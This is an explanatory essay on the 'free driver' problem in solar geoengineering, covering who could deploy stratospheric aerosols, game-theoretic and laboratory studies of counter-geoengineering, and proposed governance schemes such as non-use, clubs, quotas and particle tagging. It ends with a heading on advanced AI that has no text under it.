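A polar programme would need less new technology. The stratosphere is lower near the poles, so an operator could use modified versions of existing aircraft, as SRM360 explains. More countries could therefore take part, and they could start sooner. But the same amount of material cools the planet much less if it is released at high latitudes than in the tropics. A country that mainly wanted to protect Arctic ice might accept that, but one that wanted relief from heat in the tropics would get much less for its money.

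Several middle-sized powers could also pool their aircraft, bases and diplomatic influence. Horton and colleagues leave out coalitions because their question is about unilateral action. A coalition would be harder to intimidate than one country, but its more cautious members could hold it back.

Reynolds and Wagner's *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering* describes a different scenario, in which private groups such as environmental organisations release particles from many small balloons. No single launcher would need a fleet or an air force, and a government could tolerate the launches or secretly sponsor them while denying responsibility. Cutting off trade with one country would do little to stop a movement with members in many countries.

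Balloons would be hard to scale up. If each carries 1 kg of sulphur dioxide, matching the 200,000 tonnes in SAIL's first year would take 200 million of them. Larger balloons would mean fewer launches, but balloon delivery costs about $40,000 a tonne, 28 times as much as SAIL. The same 0.02 °C of cooling would then cost $8 billion a year, or $8,000 from each of a million supporters. That seems unlikely to happen without a government's money. The balloons could still cause other problems, such as a diplomatic dispute or confusion over who was responsible for what.

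### The companies

Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits" to pay for it, but it has no means of changing the global temperature. Its co-founder Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, has the attitude of a free driver. In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*, he describes the company's work as acting in an emergency and says "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

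Stardust, a US-Israeli company developing SAI technology, has much more money. According to *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter's review of the year, the company raised $60 million in its latest funding round and $75 million in total, the largest venture investment so far in a company of this kind. It planned controlled experiments in the air for April 2026 and hoped to see deployment by the end of the decade. But $75 million is about 2% of what the SAIL programme would need before it began operating.

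Stardust's business depends on governments. It is seeking government contracts, and in early 2025 it hired the law firm Holland & Knight to lobby the US Congress. Its paper *From Particles to Policy* (2026) proposes technical building blocks that would help several states coordinate a deployment. The company could therefore supply a free driver, or a group of states acting together, but could not be a free driver itself. If it succeeded, a government could buy a working system instead of spending years developing one. Because Stardust would profit from the sale, it also has a strong incentive to persuade governments that they need more cooling.

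Interest in the field is growing. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has awarded £45 million to 21 climate intervention projects, five of which focus on small outdoor experiments. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for a campaign group that opposes geoengineering, describes a massive increase in funding for high-altitude research. *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, November 2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. None of this funding comes close to paying for a fleet. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026), a Harvard University account also from November 2026, reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

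### If only a few countries can drive

If only a few countries can keep a programme going, the level depends on which of them wants the most, rather than on which country in the world does. In the five-country example, if only the countries that want 1 and 2 units can keep a programme going, and neither can stop the other, they would supply 2 units instead of 4. The average loss would fall from 1.875 to 0.775, which is still about twice the loss with no geoengineering. If the country that wants 4 units can also keep a programme going, the level stays at 4.

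A powerful country might also want more cooling than its climate alone would justify. Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, suggests that governments could value SAI as a display of power, provided the programme was conspicuous and few others could match it. The 2050 scenario, which only two countries may be able to sustain, fits that description. A hot, poor country with more reason to cool the planet would be much less able to keep doing so, and its best chance may be to persuade one of those two to act for it.

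## How do other actors respond to a free driver?

In Weitzman's model, countries that want less cooling must accept the level the free driver chooses. Besides complaining or imposing sanctions, real governments could warm the planet back up, cut emissions so that the free driver wants less cooling, or join it in a coalition and bargain over the level. Economists have modelled all of these responses, and some have paid students to play simplified versions of them as laboratory games.

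### Warming the planet back up

In *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (2018), Parker, Horton and Keith describe two kinds of counter-geoengineering. A countervailing method leaves the cooling particles in place and releases something that warms the planet, such as a short-lived greenhouse gas or particles that trap outgoing heat. A neutralising method acts on the cooling particles, perhaps by adding a base to acidic sulphate droplets or by making particles clump together and fall out of the stratosphere sooner. Neither kind exists yet. Parker and colleagues think neutralising would be the better strategy, because it adds no new warming agent and might look less hostile.

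A country's threat to use either method must be credible. The method must cost little compared with the damage the country expects from the cooling, though it can cost more than the cooling itself. Its side effects must be tolerable, and it must wear off about as fast as the particles it counters. Sulphur hexafluoride is a very strong greenhouse gas, but it doesn't meet this last requirement because it stays in the air for over 3,000 years. Parker and colleagues compare its large-scale use to a doomsday device.

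A simple game shows how a believable threat can deter a country from acting alone. Country A decides whether to cool the planet, and country B then decides whether to counter the cooling. B would rather counter it than put up with it, and both would rather have no intervention than two that cancel out. A knows that B would respond and leave it worse off than if it had never started, so A doesn't start and B never has to use its technology.

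B therefore has a veto. It could use the veto to make A negotiate or insist that A cut its emissions first. But it could also block a deployment that almost every other country wanted, or demand concessions for allowing it. If A doubts that B is serious, both might go ahead and escalate, each hoping that the other will back down.

The threat works in this game because A prefers no cooling to a contest with B. Heyen and colleagues modeled when a free driver would have that preference. In their model, two countries choose their interventions at the same time, and the temperature changes by the sum of the two. Each country suffers a loss that rises with the square of the gap between the actual temperature and the one it wants. The cost of its own intervention also rises with the square of the intervention's size, so each extra degree of cooling costs more than the last.

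Suppose one country wants 4 °C of cooling and the other wants none. Let each country's loss be the square of its distance from the temperature it wants, plus half the square of its own intervention. A one-degree miss then counts twice as much as one degree of intervention, close to the ratio of 2.15 that Heyen and colleagues estimate.

Each country then does best by closing two thirds of the gap between the temperature the other leaves and the one it wants. Acting alone, the keen country cools the planet by 2.67 °C and stops there because of the rising cost. If the other country can warm the planet, it wants to offset two thirds of that cooling. Each responds to the other by doing more, until the keen country is cooling by 4.8 °C and the other is warming by 3.2 °C. Heyen and colleagues call this a climate clash.

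| Outcome | Net cooling (°C) | Keen country's loss | Other country's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen country acts alone | 2.67 | 5.33 | 7.11 | 12.44 |
| Climate clash | 1.6 | 17.28 | 7.68 | 24.96 |
| Joint deployment treaty | 1.78 | 5.33 | 3.56 | 8.89 |
| Moratorium | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The clash doubles the combined loss. Even the country that wanted no cooling does slightly worse than under free driving, because it spends more on warming than it gains from a better temperature.

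The countries can avoid a clash by signing a treaty beforehand. Under a joint deployment treaty, they share the work of producing the level that minimizes their combined loss. Under a moratorium, neither intervenes. The model allows no side payments, so each country signs only if it would be better off with the treaty than without one.

When nobody can counter the cooling, the keen country in this example has no reason to sign a treaty, since it loses 5.33 whether it acts alone or deploys jointly. With counter-geoengineering, failing to agree leads to a clash, which is worse for both countries than either treaty. But the keen country then wants joint deployment and the other wants a moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that such disagreements end in a moratorium, because doing nothing is the status quo. The combined loss is then 16, which is worse than under free driving. If the countries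 chose joint deployment instead, it would be 8.89, the best possible result. So whether counter-geoengineering helps these two countries depends on which treaty they are assumed to pick.

Heyen and colleagues also estimated the model's costs and benefits for a world where the two countries want 2.1 °C of cooling on average. With these estimates, their formulas give the following outcomes, depending on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are.

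| Gap between preferred temperatures | Without counter-geoengineering | With counter-geoengineering | Effect on combined welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 °C | Both countries cool | Both countries cool | None |
| 0.8–1.9 °C | Free driving | Climate clash | Worse |
| 1.9–2.0 °C | Free driving | Joint deployment | Better |
| 2.0–3.6 °C | Joint deployment | Joint deployment | None |
| 3.6–4.0 °C | Joint deployment | Moratorium | Worse |
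| 4.0–5.8 °C | Free driving | Moratorium | Worse |
| Above 5.8 °C | Free driving | Moratorium | Better |

The free driver prefers a moratorium to a clash only when the gap is more than 3.6 °C, so the simple account of deterrence holds only when the disagreement is large. Even then, deterrence lowers combined welfare until the gap reaches 5.8 °C, because it prevents cooling that would have done more good than harm. If the countries chose joint deployment whenever both treaties were possible, counter-geoengineering would do harm only for gaps of 0.8 to 1.9 °C.

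The outcome also depends on the price of counter-geoengineering. Joint deployment has its best prospects when countering costs about five times as much as cooling, and a moratorium when it costs about a fifth as much. If countering is extremely expensive, the result is close to ordinary free driving. In a version with one keen country and six moderate ones, the threat of countering made the keen country willing to join smaller groups over a wider range of disagreements, but it was still reluctant to join a treaty in which all seven counted equally.

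Countries also need a reason to keep an agreement. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* models two countries that make a new choice each period and never cooperate again after a breach. In its example, one country wants the planet 2 °C cooler and the other wants it 1 °C warmer. Without an agreement, their combined cooling and warming totals 3 units but lowers the temperature by only a third of a degree. With an agreement, they could reach the same temperature with a ninth of the effort.

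Agreements are less stable when countries think geoengineering is riskier. Countries that see more risk would hold back even in a clash, so a clash is a weaker punishment for breaking the agreement. This result assumes that both countries see the same risk and that each would notice if the other broke the agreement.

### Cutting emissions so that the driver wants less

Countries that a free driver might harm have an added motive to cut emissions, because the free driver has less reason to cool the planet if it is less hot. McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024) call this the anti-driver incentive in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*. Many people worry about the opposite effect, often called moral hazard, in which the prospect of cheap cooling weakens efforts to cut emissions.

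In their model, countries first decide how much to cut and then whether to deploy. Country i wants gᵢ units of geoengineering for every unit by which the world's emission cuts fall short of the best level. The free driver is the country with the highest value, g_max. Let v be what a country gains from each unit up to its preferred level, and w what it loses from each unit beyond that. With the cost of cutting emissions suitably scaled, country i cuts

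a − v gᵢ + w(g_max − gᵢ),

where a is what it would cut if solar geoengineering did not exist. The middle term is the moral hazard, since a country that expects useful cooling can cut less. The last term is the anti-driver incentive. It grows with the harm from unwanted cooling and with the distance between what the country wants and what the driver wants.

A country cuts more than it otherwise would if gᵢ/g_max is less than w/(v + w), which is Weitzman's λ. If λ is 3/4, every country that wants less than three quarters of what the driver wants will cut more. In the five-country example, that is every country except the driver, which always cuts less.

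In this model, the threat of geoengineering increases the world's total emission cuts if the average preferred level of geoengineering is less than λ times the highest. This is also Weitzman's condition for free driving to be worse than no geoengineering at all, so the threat increases total cuts in exactly the cases where a free driver would do more harm than good.

In McEvoy and colleagues' five-country examples, each country cuts emissions by 0.2 units without solar geoengineering, for a total of 1, while the best total is 5. The threat of geoengineering lowers the total to 0.9 when a unit too much geoengineering does as much harm as a unit too little and countries' preferences are fairly evenly spread. In a second example, a unit too much does almost 15 times as much harm as a unit too little, and four countries want far less geoengineering than the fifth, the free driver. Those four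 raise their cuts to 1.22 units each, which brings the total to 5, and the free driver no longer wants to deploy any geoengineering.

The driver does extremely well from this because it cuts only 0.12 units itself, while the other four cut enough to make its threat unnecessary. McEvoy and colleagues concede that the penalties in this example look extreme.

Their third example uses an index of vulnerability to climate change to set preferences for the United Nations' five regional groups. With Weitzman's three-to-one weighting, total emissions cuts without an agreement come to 0.99, almost the same as in a world without geoengineering. No stable agreement includes more than two regions, and the best of them closes only 19% of the gap between acting separately and the best possible result. The free driver in this example is the African group, which contains none of the ten countries that Horton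 and colleagues think could build a fleet, so the example shows how demand for cooling might differ between regions but not who could act on it.

A laboratory experiment found somewhat stronger support. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2022), Cherry and colleagues had groups of players decide how much to contribute to avoiding a shared climate loss, with and without the possibility of geoengineering. McEvoy and colleagues report that the threat of geoengineering increased players' efforts on average. Cherry also helped develop the anti-driver model, so the experiment is not an independent test.

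A driver could expand its programme in about a decade, but emission cuts take much longer to change the temperature because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. Countries that wait until the aircraft are ready will be too late to respond by cutting emissions.

### Coalitions that keep others out

Several countries could deploy together and agree on the level of cooling. Such a coalition has less reason to add members than an agreement to cut emissions, in which each new member makes further cuts. A coalition that can cool the planet cheaply has little need for another member's money, and a new member with different preferences may move the level away from what the founders want. Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira modelled this problem in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (2013).

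The five-country example shows why a coalition's founders might refuse new members. Suppose the countries that want 2 and 4 units form a coalition, and no outsider can deploy. With λ at 3/4, the best level for the two of them is 2. If they admit the country that wants 1 unit, the best level for the three becomes 1, and each founder loses 0.25 more than before. The newcomer gains 0.75, so it would want to join.

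According to McEvoy and colleagues, coalitions in the 2013 model can be both large and stable. But the model assumes that only members can deploy, which removes the free-driver problem. In the example, the country that wants 4 units loses 0.5 inside the two-member coalition and nothing if it acts alone, so it would join only if it needed its partner's aircraft, bases or protection. Exclusive coalitions are therefore more plausible for middle-sized powers than for the United States or China.

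In *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues have started to test such groups in a model of 155 countries. They consider coalitions of up to four large countries, with at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil in each. They assume that only these four could develop and deploy the technology alone. There are 438,204 such coalitions. The first results cover 1,833 scenarios and measure income losses in 2100.

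Results depended mostly on which of the four powers belonged to the coalition and how far its members' populations were from the equator. Coalitions centred between the equator and 15° north did best when they could release particles at any latitude, keeping losses no higher than in a world that held warming to 1.5 °C without geoengineering. Coalitions with two or more of the four powers also tended to do better than the alternatives, except when they paired the United States with China.

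These results suggest that a small group could choose a level that suits most of the world, provided it includes the right countries. They don't yet show that such a group would last. Andreoni and colleagues plan to test that by letting members leave. The four powers could then deploy alone, but other members would lose access to the technology. They cite Horton and colleagues for their list of four, but that paper lists ten countries that could build a fleet and only two that could keep it flying.

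### Deploying before the driver does

Hartzmark and Shue examine what the economic consequences would be if countries that expect a free driver started a joint programme before it acts. They do not model the negotiations. Deployment follows a fixed rule, and they treat the programme as the same whether the vulnerable country launches it or other countries coordinate first.

Under their main rule, deployment begins when warming reaches 2 °C, with carbon dioxide at about 512 parts per million, up from 427 in the model's starting year. The programme then cancels all further warming. Hartzmark and Shue argue that anything less would fail because the vulnerable country would add the missing cooling itself. A coalition that moves first would therefore decide who flies the planes but could not choose less cooling.

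The programme gives the world something like insurance against extreme heat. Carbon dioxide continues to build up while it runs, and Hartzmark and Shue call the warming that the programme hides "ecological debt". They assume a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends for good, or about 39% over a century. If it ends, the world gets the hidden warming all at once and permanently loses some of its productivity. The loss reaches 12.5% if carbon dioxide has risen to 800 parts per million.

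Even so, in their baseline calculation, welfare is higher with geoengineering than without it. New clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before deployment begins, and when it doesn't, the world gains decades of lower temperatures before the debt becomes large. Geoengineering can reduce welfare if termination is very likely and also does substantial damage at moderate carbon levels. The best rule they tried was to start immediately and prevent all further warming.

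In the model, the prospect of deployment alone raises the present value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5% and lowers the best carbon tax by about 3.4%. At high enough carbon levels, it raises the best tax instead, because another ton of emissions adds to the potential termination shock and so does more harm than it would without geoengineering.

The model assumes that nobody ever restarts the programme once it stops, which is more pessimistic than Parker and Irvine's work would suggest. But it is far too optimistic about disagreement for a study of free driving, because it measures welfare with a single representative household for the whole world, so nobody in it wants less cooling than the driver provides. It also leaves out side effects while the programme is running. The calculation is useful for comparing avoided warming with termination risk, but we can't use it to judge whether the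 gains would outweigh the harm to countries that object.

This also helps explain why Hartzmark and Shue expect geoengineering to weaken climate policy at first, whereas McEvoy and colleagues find that it can strengthen policy. Hartzmark and Shue model a world with one household, which has no victims of overcooling and so no anti-driver incentive.

### What players did when they could push back

Abatayo and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which players had targets of 2, 6 or 10 units. The players with the highest target set the level, as Weitzman's model predicts. They also tested what happens when players can reverse one another's production.

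Its 144 participants were students at the University of Bologna, in teams of two. Each team played ten rounds against one other team and then 15 rounds in a group of six teams. Teams in six of these groups could only produce units, while teams in the other six could produce or remove up to 15 each. Removing a unit cost the same as producing one.

When removal is possible, theory predicts that teams will waste effort offsetting each other. The two keenest teams would each produce 15 units, the two least keen would each remove 15, and the middle two would add 6 between them. The total would be 6, the best level for the group, but reaching it would take 66 units of effort.

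| Groups of six teams | Production only | Production and removal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted total | 10 | 6 |
| Average total | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Predicted earnings, as a share of the maximum | 87% | 67% |
| Actual earnings, as a share of the maximum | 82% | 34% |
| Earnings per round of a team with target 10 | 115 | 23 |
| Earnings per round of a team with target 6 | 109 | 67 |
| Earnings per round of a team with target 2 | 70 | 33 |

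The group total averaged 6.0 but varied widely. Groups hit 6 exactly in only 4.4% of rounds. The total was zero or less in about 23% of rounds and 15 or more in about 16%. Missing 6 cost groups 44% of the maximum earnings, twice the 22% they lost through wasted effort.

Abatayo and colleagues think that many teams avoided extreme choices to prevent an escalation. This restraint made their behaviour hard for the others to predict, and every team's best choice depended on what the rest would do. The misses shrank with practice but never disappeared. They were a much smaller problem when only two teams played, where the loss was 8% of the maximum.

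Countering stopped the keenest teams from setting the level, but it made every type of team poorer, including the ones it should have protected. If nobody had produced or removed anything, the groups would have earned 75% of the maximum. They earned slightly more than that under free driving, and far less when teams could counter it.

The result suggests that Heyen and colleagues understate the damage that follows if the threat of counter-geoengineering fails, because countries in their model never misjudge one another. It does not show that the threat fails, since these players could not sign a treaty.

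The same five economists tested side payments in the study led by Ghidoni. The payoffs in the first experiment show why payments should work. When a team with a target of 2 faces one with a target of 10, the keen team produces 10 units and earns 110, while the other earns 70. If the keen team produced only 2 units, it would earn 62 and the other 150. Paying the keen team any amount between 48 and 80 to make that cut would leave both teams better off.

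The modest gains that Ghidoni and colleagues found were even smaller in larger groups. One likely reason is that several teams benefit when the keenest team holds back, so each would prefer that another team pay it to do so. A structured treaty worked moderately better than free-form offers between pairs and gave players fewer options to consider.

Marco Casari, one of the five, compares such experiments to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel (University of Bologna, *Solar geoengineering to cool the earth*). They can reveal flawed rules before anyone adopts them. If students with simple payoffs and full information can't make side payments work reliably, a proposal that relies on such payments needs a better explanation of why governments would succeed.

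The experiments are a much weaker guide to how large the losses would be. A team lost the equivalent of five euro cents for being one unit away from its target, and participants took home about €20 for two hours. Teams had a minute or two to decide and could not talk to their rivals. Governments could negotiate for months or years while a programme grew, which should prevent some of the wild swings seen in the laboratory. But governments would have to guess each other's preferences, which the teams knew exactly.

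## What rules have been proposed to restrain a free driver of the climate?

No treaty in force prevents a country from cooling the planet for peaceful purposes. Governments have agreed only on cautious guidance, and a few have outlawed experiments on their own territory. Weitzman's assembly was one proposed remedy. Other proposals would ban the technology, put a small group of states in charge of it, give every country a quota, or start with an agreement on how to measure what everyone is doing.

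### The law in late 2026

The nearest thing to a global rule is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. According to the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* page, governments should allow no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until it has an adequate scientific basis and they have considered the risks. Small studies in a "controlled setting" are exempt if they are necessary to gather specific data and pass a prior assessment. The decision only "invites" governments to consider this guidance, although campaigners call it a moratorium. The United States has never joined the convention.

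Governments have done little to follow up the decision. In 2012 the parties reaffirmed it, noted that they did not agree on where a proper control system should be based, and asked one another to report on what they had done. After two requests, in 2013 and 2015, five of the convention's nearly 200 parties had replied: Bolivia, Canada, Estonia, France and the United Kingdom. In 2024 the parties reaffirmed the decision again and urged governments to implement it. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, welcomed this as a step beyond the original text. The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), does not list geoengineering among the scientific topics they decided on.

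The London Protocol, which controls dumping at sea, is binding. Its parties adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering in 2013, but it takes effect only when two thirds of them accept it, and far fewer have. Even if it took effect, it would cover material put in the sea, not in the stratosphere. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1978 covers the atmosphere but prohibits only military and other hostile uses.

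That leaves customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty. Each state must take care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm to others. The biodiversity convention's parties called such duties an "incomplete basis for global regulation", in a passage reproduced on InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering* page. One difficulty is that a country would struggle to prove that a free driver caused its drought. Lazard (2026) explains in *Planetary Power*, a collection of essays on the politics of geoengineering, that climate models disagree about whether cooling would bring some regions more rain or less.

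Attempts to start a wider discussion have failed too. Lazard counts two proposed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly, neither of which passed. Switzerland led both attempts, and neither would have banned anything. It proposed an assessment of the technology in 2019 and a group of experts to study it in 2024.

Some governments have acted alone. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering, after the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons there without permission. In 2024 Tennessee banned the release of chemicals to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Such laws can stop a start-up with balloons, but a national government with a fleet of aircraft could fly it from somewhere else.

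### Four alternatives to a world assembly

| Proposal | Who decides | What it forbids | How others would notice a breach | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use agreement | Each government that signs | Development, outdoor experiments and deployment | The core commitments include no inspections | They include no penalties |
| Moratorium run by a small club | Thirty or fewer states, each with a veto at first | Deployment, but not research | A shared scientific body reviews experiments | Little at first, though members could add penalties later |
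| National quotas | Each country, within its own share | Cooling beyond that share | Countries must deploy openly | Other countries adjust their own cooling |
| Shared measurement | Whichever states join | Exceeding a limit they have agreed | Instruments measure the particle layer, and tags show who made the particles | The states decide |

The last column has little in it because a penalty only works if somebody can impose it. If Horton and colleagues are right that the United States and China could each continue despite strong opposition, no rule is likely to hold unless both countries want it to.

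### Banning the technology

A group of academics proposed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in January 2022. It asks governments for five commitments: no public money to develop the technology, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment, and no support in international bodies for solar geoengineering as a policy option. Its supporters think that today's international institutions could not govern solar geoengineering fairly or effectively, so governments should stop the technology before anyone has to govern it. There was some new evidence for this view in November 2026, when the UN climate conference in Antalya closed without agreeing on its main decision.

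Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors made the legal case the same month, in a journal article that the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises. In recent advisory opinions, international courts have treated precaution as part of the care that states owe one another. Precaution ordinarily means holding back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors argue that nobody can safely gather this evidence for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale deployment would reveal its effects on the climate and ecosystems. They would therefore rule out development and outdoor experiments as well as deployment, but allow ordinary atmospheric and climate research.

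They are right that a small test can't show how a decade of cooling would change the monsoon. But it could show whether particles clump together or how a plume spreads, and a bad result might rule a method out. The 2010 biodiversity decision also weakens their case, since it invokes precaution and still allows small studies, although it leaves unclear whether an outdoor test could take place in a "controlled setting". A working paper that the UN Environment Programme published in May 2026 reached the opposite conclusion from theirs, finding that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change at present but that further research under global oversight would be prudent.

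A more basic problem with a ban is that countries can refuse to sign it. As with Weitzman's assembly, the keenest country could stay out and still set the level for everyone. The ban would then bind only cautious countries. Critics add that it leaves a later driver, and the countries affected by its choices, knowing less about what the particles will do. In ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), Trish Lavery of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that a country with no wish to use the technology might still want to know "what it means if it's done to you". ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds her work.

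The best reply is that no free driver exists yet, because nobody has built the aircraft. If all ten countries that could build them refused to pay for development, acting alone would stay expensive for everyone, including countries that never signed. The commitments only partly suit this purpose. Refusing patents makes an invention less profitable, but it also leaves the inventor no legal right to stop others from copying it. A ban on public funding would not stop private investors from backing companies such as Stardust.

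Much of the dispute therefore depends on what people would do with better knowledge. It could help a free driver avoid the worst mistakes, such as spraying in only one hemisphere. It could also make it cheaper to start, and in Weitzman's model a small fall in price can take the world from no cooling to far too much. Satellites that monitor the stratosphere mainly help the countries that might be harmed, and the legal argument for non-use seems to allow them. Designing a high-altitude aircraft mainly helps the driver. The two sides of the dispute disagree most about small outdoor experiments, because these help both the driver and the countries at risk to some degree.

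### A moratorium run by a small club

A moratorium on deployment could still allow research. In *On the Design of an International Governance Framework for Geoengineering*, Lloyd and Oppenheimer (2014) proposed that a club of thirty or fewer states run such a moratorium. Its core members would be states that are vulnerable to climate change and able to deploy the technology. Groups such as the Alliance of Small Island States could hold rotating seats on behalf of vulnerable countries that can't deploy it. A scientific body would coordinate research and assess proposed experiments.

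By default, each member would have an equal vote and a veto. The club's legal powers would be weak at first, since governments rarely accept strict obligations when the science is uncertain. Members could tighten the rules later, and the treaty might eventually let a supermajority approve deployment.

Lloyd and Oppenheimer expect states to join mainly to stop one another from acting alone. They also think the timing of negotiations matters. Countries agreed to the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before they had much invested in the activities those treaties prohibit. By the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, some states already had nuclear weapons. The treaty divided the world into haves and have-nots, and India opposed it largely for that reason.

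Lloyd and Oppenheimer cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of a club that grew. It began with 24 signatories and now has 198 parties. But *From Particles to Policy* points out that the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped developing countries pay for the transition. Their proposed club would start with no comparable reward or penalty.

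Small groups usually find it easier to agree, especially if they can choose members with similar views. A club that exists to prevent free-driving can't be so selective, because any capable state it leaves out could become the driver. The veto also gives the member that wants the most cooling a reason to quit. In the five-country example, the country that wants no cooling would use its veto to hold the level at zero. That is close to the best level for the world, but the country that wants 4 units would lose 1 if it stayed in the club and nothing if it left.

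### A quota for every country

Lockley (2019), in *Distributed governance of Solar Radiation Management geoengineering*, proposes restraining free drivers by capping how much each country can cool the planet. Governments would agree on the most cooling that anyone could reasonably want, probably a return to pre-industrial temperatures. They would then divide that amount among themselves, preferably according to historical emissions, and each country could use its share without asking the others. If the world had warmed by 2 °C, and the United States was responsible for a quarter of past emissions, the United States could cool the planet by up to 0.5 °C. Russia might prefer a warmer world and leave its share unused.

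Suppose the five countries set the maximum at 4 units and take 0.8 each. The countries that want 4 and 2 units use their full shares, which brings the level to 1.6. The other three want 1 unit or less, so they add nothing. The average loss is 0.635, about a third of the loss under free-driving but well above the 0.375 with no geoengineering. In this example, quotas prevent most of the damage from free-driving without anyone having to agree on the right level of cooling.

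Quotas would do much less for small, vulnerable countries. Lockley mentions Tuvalu as a country that might want more cooling and could pay a firm or another state to provide it. Tuvalu has only about 10,000 people, so if countries divided 2 °C of cooling by population, its share would be about two millionths of a degree. Dividing the cooling by historical emissions would also give Tuvalu almost nothing, and the largest quotas would go to the countries most responsible for the warming.

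Countries could also sell or give away their quotas. This might make everyone better off, for example if a country sold its quota to cover lost farm income, but it could also let rich countries collect most of the quotas. Lockley suggests limits, such as capping any pool of quotas at 25% of the total, but concedes that these would be hard to enforce because governments could hide trades in negotiations about something else.

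Having several operators would make a sudden stop less dangerous, since others could increase their cooling if one dropped out, provided their quotas allowed it. But nothing in the scheme forces a country to stay within its quota. Lockley relies on social norms, and compares the world to a hot railway carriage in which passengers control the windows behind their own seats. People rarely reach across to open someone else's, even though no one enforces a rule.

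Lockley acknowledges that this is only casual observation, and a warm train is only mildly uncomfortable. A passenger about to faint might open every window within reach, and a government facing deadly heat could behave the same way.

### Agreeing on what to measure

Quotas and moratoria are hard to police if nobody can tell who released what, and particles from different operators would mix within weeks. *From Particles to Policy*, by three members of Stardust and the Columbia law professor Matthew Waxman, proposes technical tools to help with this.

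Governments would set a limit on how much the particles change the balance of energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Instruments would measure the mass, height, location and size of the particles in the stratosphere, and anyone with the data could calculate the effect. The results would go into a public database. An operator who exceeded the limit would break the rules, whatever happened to the weather. Nobody would have to prove that the cooling caused a particular drought. The need for that kind of proof makes the general duty not to harm other states so hard to apply.

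Manufacturers would also tag their particles. Each batch would contain a harmless pattern of trace elements or isotopes, which laboratories could match to a declared production record. Each factory would also add a hidden signature, known only to the coordinating authority and accredited laboratories, so that they could detect anyone who copied the public tag. If one operator stopped, the tags would help the others identify it, and they would have about a year to respond before surface temperatures changed.

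Countries could test the system long before any large deployment. After tiny trials of the particles, two or three states would release small amounts and try to identify each other's material in samples. More states would then join a rehearsal in which one exceeded its limit by an announced amount, to test whether the others could detect the breach and agree on a response. The paper describes deployment as premature.

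Tagging requires purpose-made solid particles, which Stardust is developing, so the company would benefit if governments required tags. A free driver could avoid identification by using ordinary sulphur. Laboratories might recognise the material as undeclared, and satellites might spot the plumes, but the missing tag would not reveal who had released it. Tags would therefore be most useful among partners who had already agreed to use them.

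Measurement also can't make countries accept a limit. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the treaty has never taken effect, because several key countries have not ratified it.

### Three attempts to negotiate

ARIA also funded an experiment in how such negotiations might go. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds and colleagues ran three two-day crisis simulations as part of a project led by the Centre for Future Generations. The 35 participants, from several countries, included academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society groups. They played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines, under conditions that mirrored current international tensions.

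The participants did not agree on a framework for governing SAI in any of the simulations. According to ARIA, strategic competition and concern for sovereignty, rather than the climate, drove the negotiations. Participants who played states used the lack of an agreed boundary between research and deployment to protect experiments at home. They often overlooked the scientific representatives, particularly early on, and misinformation made agreement harder. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves were at a disadvantage.

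The argument over research suggests that Lloyd and Oppenheimer's moratorium could face similar disputes, because it depends on that boundary. A ban on all outdoor experiments would leave less to argue about. But the non-use campaign's agreement would also need governments to sign up, and the simulations cast doubt on that because their participants could not agree on any framework.

Three exercises with 35 people can't show how often real negotiations would fail, but they can help identify where talks might break down. Governments would have years rather than two days, and they could bargain with trade, aid or military support. The organisers were also particularly interested in conflict, which Young had argued for studying in an earlier article, *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (Möller and Young, 2026).

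The same project produced four scenarios set in 2036, drawing on more than 250 policymakers, scientists and members of the public, and separately on 22 experts. In one, a country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can verify the claim. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) concludes that independent monitoring would be useful whatever position a country takes on SAI. It also warns that states without their own experts may negotiate from a weaker position, whether they want to permit deployment or prevent it. Governments could start on monitoring and training before they agree on how much cooling to allow.

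## Does building or releasing advanced AI meet the free-driver conditions?

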